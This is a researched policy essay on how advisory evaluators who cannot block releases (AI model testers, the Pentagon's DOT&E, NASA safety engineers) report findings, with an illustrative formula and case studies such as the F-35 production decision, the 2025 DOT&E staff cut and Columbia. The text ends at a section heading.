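# Reporting Lines and Escalation Channels for AI Evaluators Who Cannot Stop a Launch

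## What a reporting line gives an evaluator who cannot stop a launch

An advisory evaluator is a person or body that examines a system and reports on it but cannot stop its release. Most outside organisations that test advanced AI models are in this position. They often test a model before the public can use it, but the company that built it decides whether to release it. Weapons testers, spaceflight safety engineers and financial auditors have worked under similar limits for decades.

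An evaluator who cannot stop a launch depends for their effect partly on the quality of the tests and partly on where the results go. A reporting line is the standing arrangement that determines who appoints, pays and listens to an evaluator. An escalation channel is the agreed route for taking an unresolved disagreement to a higher or outside authority.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these evaluations. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI's first agreements,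 in November, gave far less access than the company had promised. But better access would solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator who can read everything still needs someone to report concerns to, and that person may be free to ignore the warning.

### Who decides on a release

Someone has binding authority over a release if it cannot go ahead without their consent. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad. Advisory authority is only the right to be heard. According to the paper, an outsider at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

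Even OpenAI's own safety reviewers have only an advisory role. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or conclude that the safeguards are insufficient and recommend changes. The chief executive or designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation.

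The Safety and Security Committee, one level up, is the part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the full board can together delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The board may also reverse a decision by the chief executive. However, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations, so its first account of a launch comes from the people whose decision it oversees. The committee can demand further reports, but it has to know that there is something to ask about.

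Outside evaluators have no fixed place in this chain. OpenAI works with third parties if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and finds a suitable tester, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent expert opinion. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still made outside input optional, stating that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". For release decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach. These details may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

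### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers have long had terms for the evaluator's side of this relationship. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of a system, often its software, by people outside the team that builds it. IEEE, the engineering association, defined IV&V by three parameters in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. If a separate tool, such as a compiler or system simulator, would cost too much, they may share the developers' version, but they must test it first because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software.

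Under managerial independence, an organisation separate from both the developers and the program's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and program management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval or facing pressure from them.

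Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer controls the checkers' budget, so the developer cannot stop an unwelcome analysis by moving the funding elsewhere.

IEEE (2024) lists a newer edition of the standard as active. NASA still uses the three parameters, and its handbook entry *SWE-141* describes them in much the same terms.

Real arrangements often have some of the three kinds of independence and lack others. The classical form has all three. National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, cites the US Navy's Trident submarine program, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. In a weaker form, the checkers work for a different company from the developers but take direction and money from the same office. In the weakest, "embedded" IV&V, the checkers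 belong to the development contractor and report to the same level of management as the developers. The study's committee thought this could barely count as independent. The term can mislead readers of AI policy, because an embedded evaluator at an AI company comes from an outside organisation and may keep an outside employer and budget. Both kinds of embedded evaluator are exposed to peer pressure because they sit beside the people they are examining.

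The US Air Force told the same committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. A very independent evaluator can therefore report too late, which is the best argument for bringing AI evaluators in-house.

An evaluator can also lack full financial independence even if it charges no fee. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from AI companies beyond access and some free computing, but it has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

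All three parameters concern the evaluator's freedom. None of them requires program management to answer a finding or act on it, so a launch could go ahead without any reply to an evaluator who has all three in full.

### Five ways advice can change a decision

A reporting line can take an evaluator's advisory finding to the decision-maker unfiltered, require the decision-maker to record any decision to override it, send it to a second authority with financial or legal power, make it public, or hold up the launch decision until it arrives.

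Warnings most often lose their force by being filtered on the way up. Each person who summarises a finding for the next level has to shorten it, and may drop the qualifications or the sense of urgency. Someone with a launch date to meet may also soften it on purpose. IEEE's rule of simultaneous delivery prevents developers from editing a report before management receives it. But an unfiltered report helps only if the decision-maker did not already know its contents and would care about them.

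In a recorded override, a named person decides to go ahead despite a warning, and the organisation keeps a record of the decision. NASA has a modest version, in which a major project that meets the criteria for independent software checking but goes without it needs a formal waiver. NASA traces the rule to advice that an "accountable individual" should accept the risk and document it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want something similar for AI releases. They say the challenge has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome. If staff log the objection afterwards, the record proves only that somebody objected. Naming the person responsible also serves no purpose if nothing ever follows from the record.

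A mandatory response requires less than an override. The recipient of a finding must answer it, usually in writing and by a deadline. A junior employee can often do this, whereas an override ties the choice to the person who made it.

Findings have a different kind of force when they also go to a second authority, such as a legislature that funds the program or a regulator that can fine the company. Companies with outside financial auditors have an audit committee, the committee of the board that hires and oversees the auditor, so the auditor can report to someone other than the managers whose accounts are in question. NASA's technical authority consists of engineering, safety and medical officials who oversee technical requirements outside the program manager's chain of command. For AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that serious concerns go first to a designated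 senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if they remain unresolved, and in exceptional cases to government. The paper acknowledges that the outside channels may be hard to establish while embedded assessment is voluntary. This is a serious limitation, because a company that can decline the whole arrangement can also decline the part that leads to a regulator.

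Publication puts an evaluator's findings before customers, investors, journalists and legislators, none of whom the company appointed. It usually works slowly, because a report that appears after a release cannot change that release, though it may change the next one. Much also depends on the redaction right, the examined organisation's power to have material removed before publication. Evaluators told NPR that AI has no standards for what such reports include or leave out. Some evaluation organisations publish full reports on their own websites. In other cases the public sees only a few lines in the company's system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

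The last way is a rule that the decision cannot come before the report. This guarantees that the finding exists and can be read while the choice is still open. It does not give the evaluator a veto, because the manager may read the report and launch the same afternoon. AI evaluators mostly lack this protection. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

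### An illustration with invented numbers

A small formula shows how these mechanisms could work on a manager who has a warning in hand. Suppose the manager launches despite the warning when

D > pL + R

where D is the cost of delay to the manager, p is the chance of the failure, L is the loss the manager would bear if it happened, and R is the cost of overriding the warning. All four values below are made up, in arbitrary units.

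Let D = 10, p = 2% and L = 300, so the expected loss pL is 6. If overriding puts no burden on the manager (R = 0), the manager compares 10 with 6 and launches. If the burden is 5, because the manager has to sign a written justification that the board will read, the manager compares 10 with 11 and waits. The decision switches at R = 4. Raising R changes the decision without giving anyone a veto or changing the probability of failure.

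The other mechanisms change other terms. Unfiltered delivery corrects the manager's estimate of p. Publication can raise L, because after an accident everyone can see that the manager knew. A second authority with budgetary or statutory power can raise L or R. A rule that the decision must wait for the report lowers the relevant D, because the testing period is already in the schedule and the manager gains nothing by launching before it ends.

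The formula also doesn't show whether waiting is the right choice, because L is only the manager's share of the loss. Suppose that a failure would cost everyone together 3,000. The expected loss is then 60, far above the cost of delay, and a manager with R = 0 makes a bad launch. But if the total loss is 300, the expected loss is only 6. If delay costs everyone together 10, launching was correct and the override rule has blocked a release worth making. A cost on overriding can block good launches as well as bad ones, and it works best where managers bear little of the damage.

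More importantly, the formula assumes the warning is fixed, but a manager who faces consequences for overriding a strong warning has a reason to want a weaker one. If pressure on the evaluator turns "2%" into "1%", pL falls to 3, the right-hand side falls to 8, and the manager launches even with R = 5. In this example, lowering the estimate below about 1.7% cancels the effect of the override rule. This pressure can be indirect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes outside evaluations as happening when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them. In both cases the company controls the terms, and it can pick a gentler evaluator next time, or none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. A stronger override rule therefore needs stronger protection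 for the evaluator.

Nor does R stay put. The first override a manager signs may be an uncomfortable event, and the thirtieth may be a form.

### Seven questions for any arrangement

The same seven questions apply to a Pentagon tester, a company auditor and an AI evaluator, but the written answers need to be checked against what happens in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as an unproven claim, and they think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

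1. Who appoints and removes the evaluator? Someone who can dismiss an evaluator, or simply not renew a contract, has influence over every report. Appointment can reach down to individuals: OpenAI often approves the members of its assessors' teams, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

2. Who pays? This covers fees and budgets, and also payment in kind such as free computing or early access to models.

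3. Who sees the report first, and who may change it? A right to correct factual errors differs from a right to delete conclusions, and the limits matter. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, one of its assessors, for redactions of confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

4. Who must answer? The possibilities run from nobody, through a staff member who owes a written reply, to a named executive who has to sign an override.

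5. What waits for it? A launch, a vote or a payment may depend on the report's arrival, or the calendar may run on regardless.

6. What becomes public? This could be the full report, a summary by the company, or only the fact that an evaluation took place. The date of publication matters as well, because it determines whether outsiders can still affect the decision.

7. What protects a dissenter? An evaluating organisation may itself prefer to keep a client happy, so an individual who disagrees can face pressure from two employers at once. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends protection against retaliation by either of them, with exceptions to confidentiality agreements so that evaluators can take serious safety concerns to the authorities. The paper considers this particularly important where the parties have agreed no outside escalation channel, or where the agreed one has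 failed.

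## The Pentagon's weapons tester and its reports to Congress

The US Department of Defense has had an advisory weapons evaluator since 1983, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office). DOT&E oversees the last round of tests on a new weapon and gives the Secretary of Defense and Congress an opinion on whether the weapon works, but it cannot stop the department from buying the weapon. Federal law sets out who receives that opinion and when, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable reporting line to a legislature.

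### Why Congress created the office

According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created the office because the military services were failing to test their weapons adequately and legislators were not getting the information they needed to oversee weapons programs. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, had failed in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a later letter from Warren's office (2026).

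The services still run operational tests themselves. DOT&E approves the plans, can send observers, has access to the data and writes its own evaluation. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the nonprofit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that in developmental testing, which comes earlier, engineers check prototypes against technical specifications, and the manufacturer may run the tests. In operational testing, the services try out weapons from the production line under realistic conditions.

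DOT&E also monitors live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a weapon system, or with it, to see how well it survives or how much damage it does. The requirement for these tests grew out of a dispute over the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, struggled for years to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* credits the results with forcing the Army to rework the vehicle's armour and fire protection.

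### What the law gives the director

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs the post. The president appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must choose based on fitness alone, without regard to political affiliation. The president can dismiss the director for any reason, but must give the reasons to both houses of Congress. A president who dismissed a director over an unwelcome report would therefore have to explain the dismissal to Congress, which also receives the director's reports.

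The director can take views on testing straight to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval. The director and staff must consult the officials in charge of buying weapons but are independent of them. The director can advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it, so the office never has to defend an earlier test program of its own.

The wording on access to the Secretary used to be stronger. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the director once reported "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally". Congress struck that sentence in 1993 and a year later added the present one, under which the director "may communicate views" directly to the Secretary. The present sentence does not specify who supervises the director from day to day.

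The director has very broad rights to information. The services must promptly hand over the results of all their operational tests. The director can see any department record that he or she considers necessary for the job, and can place observers at any operational test, including during preparations.

The president's budget must show the office's own funding as a separate item, so Congress can see a proposed cut before it votes. The cost of the tests, however, comes out of the budget of the weapon under test. The office is therefore not fully independent financially, because a program manager who is short of money has a reason to want a smaller test. The director's power to approve test plans, including their projected funding, partly makes up for this.

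Every year by January 31, the director must send a report on the department's operational and live-fire testing to the Secretary, the senior acquisition officials, the heads of the services and Congress at the same time. The director must ask the services for comments and attach them as an appendix, but sets the deadline and can issue the report without late comments. The services can therefore argue with the report in public but cannot edit it. The report must also list cases where a program departed from its agreed test requirements, any concerns this raised, and what the department is doing about them.

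If the director sends Congress a classified report, an unclassified version must go with it. Congress tightened this rule in 2022. The Biden administration had tried to mark the annual reports as "controlled unclassified information", a label that restricts circulation without classifying them, but withdrew the plan under public pressure, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in the magazine Responsible Statecraft. The amended law requires a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls" even if the original is controlled but not classified.

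The law allows the Secretary to comment on the director's reports but does not require it. Section 139 protects the director and the documents the director signs, but it makes no provision for an analyst in the office who disagrees with the director.

### From test plan to production decision

*Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, contains the rules for testing a single weapon. The rules apply to major defense acquisition programs, a legal category that would include an Army program for a new armoured vehicle if it were big enough.

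Before operational testing can begin, the DOT&E director must approve the Army's test plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many vehicles the Army must buy for the tests. DOT&E's authority is binding at this stage because the program cannot move to full production without operational testing.

Meanwhile, the factory begins low-rate initial production, which supplies the vehicles for testing. According to POGO, production before the report is often limited to about 10% of the total purchase. The test vehicles must follow the final design and come from the real production facilities, because a hand-built prototype could perform better than the vehicles soldiers later receive.

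Ordinary soldiers then use the vehicle in the field under realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's employees cannot take part unless the department also plans for them to operate or maintain the vehicle in war. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The director's office also cannot hire an outside adviser who worked on the vehicle unless the director explains in writing why the adviser will be impartial. The department's inspector general reviews each such exception.

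After the test, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the vehicle is "effective and suitable for combat". The questions are separate, so a director can say that a vehicle did well in a test that was too easy. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the Senate and the House. The committees must receive it in precisely the same form and with the same content as the Secretary did, though the Secretary can attach comments.

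The department cannot make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the director has submitted the report and the committees have received it. Even if the director finds the vehicle unfit for combat, the Secretary can approve full production the next day, and Congress can pay for it. But the Secretary has to take into account that legislators will have the finding when they vote on the money.

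The rule has an exception if the department decides to send the vehicle into operation, or to release procurement money, before the final production decision. The director must then report as soon as practicable after the earlier decision, so soldiers may already have the vehicle when the committees learn how well it works.

The rule also depends on the program's category. The department can field prototypes and new equipment faster through a route called the middle tier of acquisition. The law does not name programs on this route among those that DOT&E must oversee, although the director can add them to the office's list. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's analysts warned that the services could use this route to avoid testing.

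### The F-35 decision

The F-35 fighter shows both the effect and the limits of the waiting rule. *At Last*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Pentagon approved full-rate production on March 12, 2024, almost 23 years after Lockheed Martin won the contract. The approval came more than four years later than first planned, according to a press report quoted in the aviation forum thread *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full Rate Production 12 Mar 2024* (2024), though a forum quotation is a weak source.

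Most of the delay came from the Joint Simulation Environment, a digital simulator for the aircraft that the department took years longer than expected to get working. The operational test included missions in the simulator, so Breaking Defense reported that the program was technically stuck in initial operational testing, and therefore in low-rate production, for all that time. The director could not write the final report until the test was complete, and the department could not decide on full-rate production without the report.

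DOT&E published its classified combined report on the operational and live-fire tests in February 2024, according to its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The Defense Acquisition Board, which advises on such decisions, met on March 7. Five days later William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, signed the approval. He said the program had met all statutory and regulatory requirements. Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director of DOT&E, told Janes only that his office had delivered the report required by law (Rosenberg, 2024). POGO says the report described serious deficiencies. Because it is classified, outsiders cannot judge how serious they were or how LaPlante weighed them.

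By the day full-rate production was approved, the program had delivered more than 990 aircraft worldwide and the assembly line was close to its peak rate, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone*. More aircraft must have been on order, since deliveries trail orders. These figures include aircraft for other countries, so they do not show how far the US services had gone beyond a small first batch. But the F-35 was no longer in low-rate production in any ordinary sense, and Air & Space Forces Magazine called the new status "in some ways moot".

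The approval's one valuable effect was that the program office could now negotiate contracts covering several years at once. The rule had held up that option and the official status for more than four years, but it had not held up the building of aircraft. In terms of the previous section's illustration, the manager lost little by waiting for the simulator, because the factory kept working. This made the rule easy to obey, but it also left little to decide when the warning arrived.

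DOT&E notes that the approval came during a pause of nearly a year in which the government accepted no new aircraft from the production line. As the customer, the government can hold up aircraft by declining delivery, which DOT&E cannot do by issuing an adverse report.

The waiting rule still had some effect, because without it the department could have declared full-rate production around 2020 and left the simulator unfinished, perhaps for good. Congress would then have paid for the later aircraft without the complete test. Whether the extra evidence was worth four years without longer contracts depends on the results of the simulated missions, which are in the classified report.

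### Does the office slow weapons down?

Complaints that DOT&E takes too much time and money are nearly as old as the office. In the 1990s, the Defense Department proposed changing the office's practices to field weapons faster and more cheaply. In response, *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 weapon programs and concluded that DOT&E's oversight made realistic and thorough tests more likely. The study supports the claim that the services test differently when DOT&E oversees them, though 13 cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and more realistic testing helps only if someone acts on the results.

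The complaint came up again in 2015, when legislation in Congress targeted obstacles that its supporters believed the office, then led by J. Michael Gilmore, had created. Critics often called the office's oversight too intense and bureaucratic, according to Inside Defense's *New GAO report refutes notion DOD weapons testers impede acquisition programs*.

Service officials told GAO which programs they believed had had significant disputes with DOT&E, meaning disputes that may have raised costs or delayed the schedule. They named 42 of the 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, or about 9%. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found limited effects on cost and schedule. POGO quotes GAO as finding significant effects in "only a few cases" in a sample of the disputed programs.

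These figures are good evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, because the people who named the disputes worked for the services, which had every reason to mention them. But the count omits cases where a program manager gives in to a demand for a longer test, even though the program still pays for the test and waits for it. In slides for a conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, GAO's analysts described an inherent tension between programs and testers, and noted that withheld approvals of test plans create uncertainty. GAO's count is therefore weaker evidence about how much money and time oversight takes than about how often the two sides clash.

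The best reply to the complaint about delay is to involve testers earlier, because a flaw found in the final test is expensive to fix once the design is settled and the factory is running. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department's policies give testers a say when a program draws up its acquisition strategy, and that testing proceed in repeated rounds with users' input. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. By August 2026 neither the department nor the services had carried out any of them, according to the Warren letter of that month. Earlier involvement would probably shorten the delay without weakening the final report, but it could make testers less independent, since a tester who helped shape a program may be slower to condemn it.

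Testing weapons unavoidably causes some delay. Whether the delay is justified depends on how often the tests find serious faults, how many of those faults the department then fixes, and what troops lose while they wait with older equipment. GAO has not weighed these factors together in any of its studies.

### The staff cut of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering DOT&E to drop all functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found functions that affected the department's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The memo also ended contractor support within seven days, unless the office's leaders asked for a review of particular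 contractors.

Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they measure different things. The Washington Times (2025) reported an existing staff of 94, including 82 civilians, which makes the cut a little over half. GAO later counted 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Going from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76%. Warren's office puts the budget reduction at almost 80%.

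In the same memo, Hegseth replaced O'Toole as head of the office with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. Quade had a background in testing, but he came from one of the services whose tests DOT&E oversees, and he took over without the Senate vote that the law requires for a permanent director. He was still signing as the official "performing the duties of" director in March 2026. For at least ten months, then, the head of the office held the job because the Secretary, who receives the office's reports, had put him there.

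The reorganization also removed all but one of the posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service. The deputy directors had held this rank, which put them on roughly equal footing with two-star generals when they dealt with the services. The office gave their duties to lower-ranking analysts, in addition to the analysts' existing jobs. GAO reported that the senior posts had helped the services to see DOT&E as relevant to their decisions. Analysts still have the same legal backing when they need to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate, but they will probably find it harder to get a meeting.

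GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) bases its account of the consequences largely on interviews with the analysts who remained. They had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know, and one resulting gap was in electronic warfare. For about two months they could not access the test data, because the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which stored it, had stopped. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The analysts had an interest in describing the cut as harmful, but the lost data access and the staffing tables do not depend on their opinions.

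The number of programs under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programs had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that still others no longer needed oversight. POGO, which counted only the programs marked for operational testing, reported a fall from 251 to 152 and pointed to the XM7, the Army's new rifle. DOT&E dropped operational testing of the rifle from its list, keeping only live-fire testing, after its latest annual report had given the rifle, fitted with its new electronic sight, a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

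Supporters of the cut can argue that slow fielding harms troops, who have to fight with older weapons. In November 2025 Hegseth said that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument is reasonable in principle, and former senior officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cut could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight. But according to the Warren letter, as of May 2026 the department had given no justification for the reorganization and had not delivered the analysis of its effects that Congress had ordered.

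### How Congress responded

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Warren and Donald Norcross, a Democratic member of the House, warned that the order put the oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk. The critics quoted by name were mostly Democrats, but Congress as a whole passed a requirement in section 904 of its defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. The Secretary must request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's duties, including money for outside research support. Section 139 had long stated that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff". Neither provision defines how much is sufficient or names anyone who can enforce it.

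In the statement accompanying its spending law for 2026, Congress also gave DOT&E 60 days to report how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. A Senate committee, in one of its reports, directed GAO to investigate, which led to GAO's June report. GAO found a higher risk of "undocumented shortfalls" but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault, though a missed fault may take more than a year to come to light.

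Staffing recovered somewhat, but unevenly. GAO's unit-by-unit figures for January 2026 add up to 45 civilian positions, 50 percent more than the order allowed but only a little over a third of the old total. The cyber unit was back to nine of its ten positions, while the land warfare unit had five of its former 19.

DOT&E continued to publish unfavorable findings in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which is dated March 2026, although the law sets a January 31 deadline. According to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*, the report found a new Navy radar jammer unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable, and recorded that a new anti-radar missile had succeeded in only one of three tests.

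On July 30, 2026, Amy Henninger, by then the office's director, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The department said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. At Henninger's nomination hearing a year earlier, Warren had asked her to promise that the office's reports would inform the public as much as possible about problems with weapons, and Henninger had answered, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible."

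The security argument has some merit, since software can now search and combine decades of reports far more easily than people could. It is a weaker reason for withdrawing documents that had been public for up to 25 years, because any serious adversary could already have copied them. Responsible Statecraft found that the department had removed the pages listing the reports but that many direct links still worked, and POGO archived the reports itself. The main loss may be access to future reports, which nobody outside has copied yet.

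Critics dispute whether the department may stop publishing the reports. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) refers to a legal obligation to publish them online, and Warren and Norcross say that Congress always intended the public to have them. Section 139 requires only that Congress receive a version free of dissemination controls. If the office provides that version, the committees can share it with anyone, but the public would see it only if they chose to release it.

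Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions on August 12, 2026 and asked for answers by August 26. They wanted to see the studies behind the cut and the criteria for dropping programs from oversight, and to know when the reports would return. The administration has also proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's summary.

### What the reporting line is worth without control of the staff

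The law protects DOT&E's reports well, since nobody in the department can legally delay or soften the report that section 4171 requires. The adverse findings of March 2026 suggest that this protection held even under an acting director chosen by the Secretary. But a staff cut weakens oversight before any report is written. With fewer analysts, DOT&E examines fewer programs, and some of them with less expertise. GAO's phrase "undocumented shortfalls" describes the problems that then go unreported to Congress. A member of the armed services committees could detect an altered report by comparing it with the original, but a thin report has no fuller version to compare it with.

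The law requires the president to give both houses of Congress the reasons for dismissing the director. But section 139 did not require the Secretary to explain abolishing three quarters of the director's civilian positions, and Congress had to demand an explanation afterwards. Cutting staff would therefore be an easier way to quiet DOT&E than dismissing the director.

Still, the cut might have gone further without the statute. Hegseth's memo told the office to eliminate what the law did not require, which protected the duties Congress had written into law. Test-plan approvals and the reports on major programs stayed. The losses that GAO recorded were mostly in areas where the law is general or silent, including the number and rank of staff, contractor support, and programs outside the major category. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised these gaps with Congress, asking whether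 the law should name middle-tier programs and fix the rank of the deputy directors, and whether the department should have its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor. A duty to oversee named categories of program is much easier to check than a duty to have "sufficient" staff.

Congress also had GAO, a legislative agency whose staff the Secretary cannot cut. Most of what legislators know about the reorganisation's effects comes from GAO, while DOT&E's own report to them was overdue. An evaluator inside the organisation it examines is safer if an outside body can report on the evaluator's condition. This protection is limited because GAO depends on the department for information and for permission to publish some of it. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years of such reports, by marking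 it as controlled information.

These reporting arrangements do not help if the recipients do not want to know about problems. In his last annual report as director, Gilmore wrote that he had supplied plenty of facts about weapons in trouble, and that reform would come only when leaders had "the authority and confidence to say 'No'". He wrote this before the office's staff was cut.

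## NASA's technical authority and the path for dissent

NASA's technical authorities, the main check on its spaceflight programs, report within the agency, whereas DOT&E reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. These engineering, safety and medical officials can refuse consent to certain decisions, but the head of the agency can overrule them. NASA created the arrangement after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

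### The request for images of Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on the launch film the next day. The film did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so several of them wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to that idea. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, sent a request for images through the engineering department at Johnson Space Center in Houston, rather than through the Mission Management Team, the group of managers in charge of the flight. Meanwhile, another manager had approached the Defense Department informally. On January 22 the chair of the Mission Management Team heard about this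 and asked several managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. Nobody claimed to, and she called off the approach without asking the Debris Assessment Team.

To justify a formal requirement for images, the engineers had to show that the damage might be serious, which they could not do without the images. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA had similarly made a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

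Rodney Rocha, one of the team's two leaders, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but did not send it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On January 24 the team's analysis, which was full of uncertainties, reached the Mission Management Team as a short oral summary, and the managers concluded that the flight was not in danger. On February 1 hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

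The engineers' case never reached a manager in a form that required a decision, so no manager weighed it and rejected it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought communication was poor mainly because the Debris Assessment Team had so little direct connection to the Mission Management Team and its supporting engineering office.

### Safety staff paid by the program

NASA also had safety staff whose job was to speak up in such cases. At first NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the board found that the shuttle program's safety staff had kept quiet about foam strikes and had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

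Part of the explanation was money. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programs they oversaw. The commission that investigated Challenger called NASA's safety system "silent" and recommended a headquarters office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Each human spaceflight center kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the center's director.

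In 1990 GAO found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and it called for central funding. NASA had still not made this change by Columbia's final flight. A safety manager funded this way has to ask the program for money to investigate it, and may decide not to ask.

Before each flight, NASA and its main contractor certified that the shuttle was ready. In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that an independent safety office hold a "third key", so that no shuttle could launch without its agreement. The accident board did not consider this a perfect solution, but it thought an independent safety function should be able to shut down flight preparations, or intervene after launch if something went wrong.

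### The board's recommendation and NASA's version

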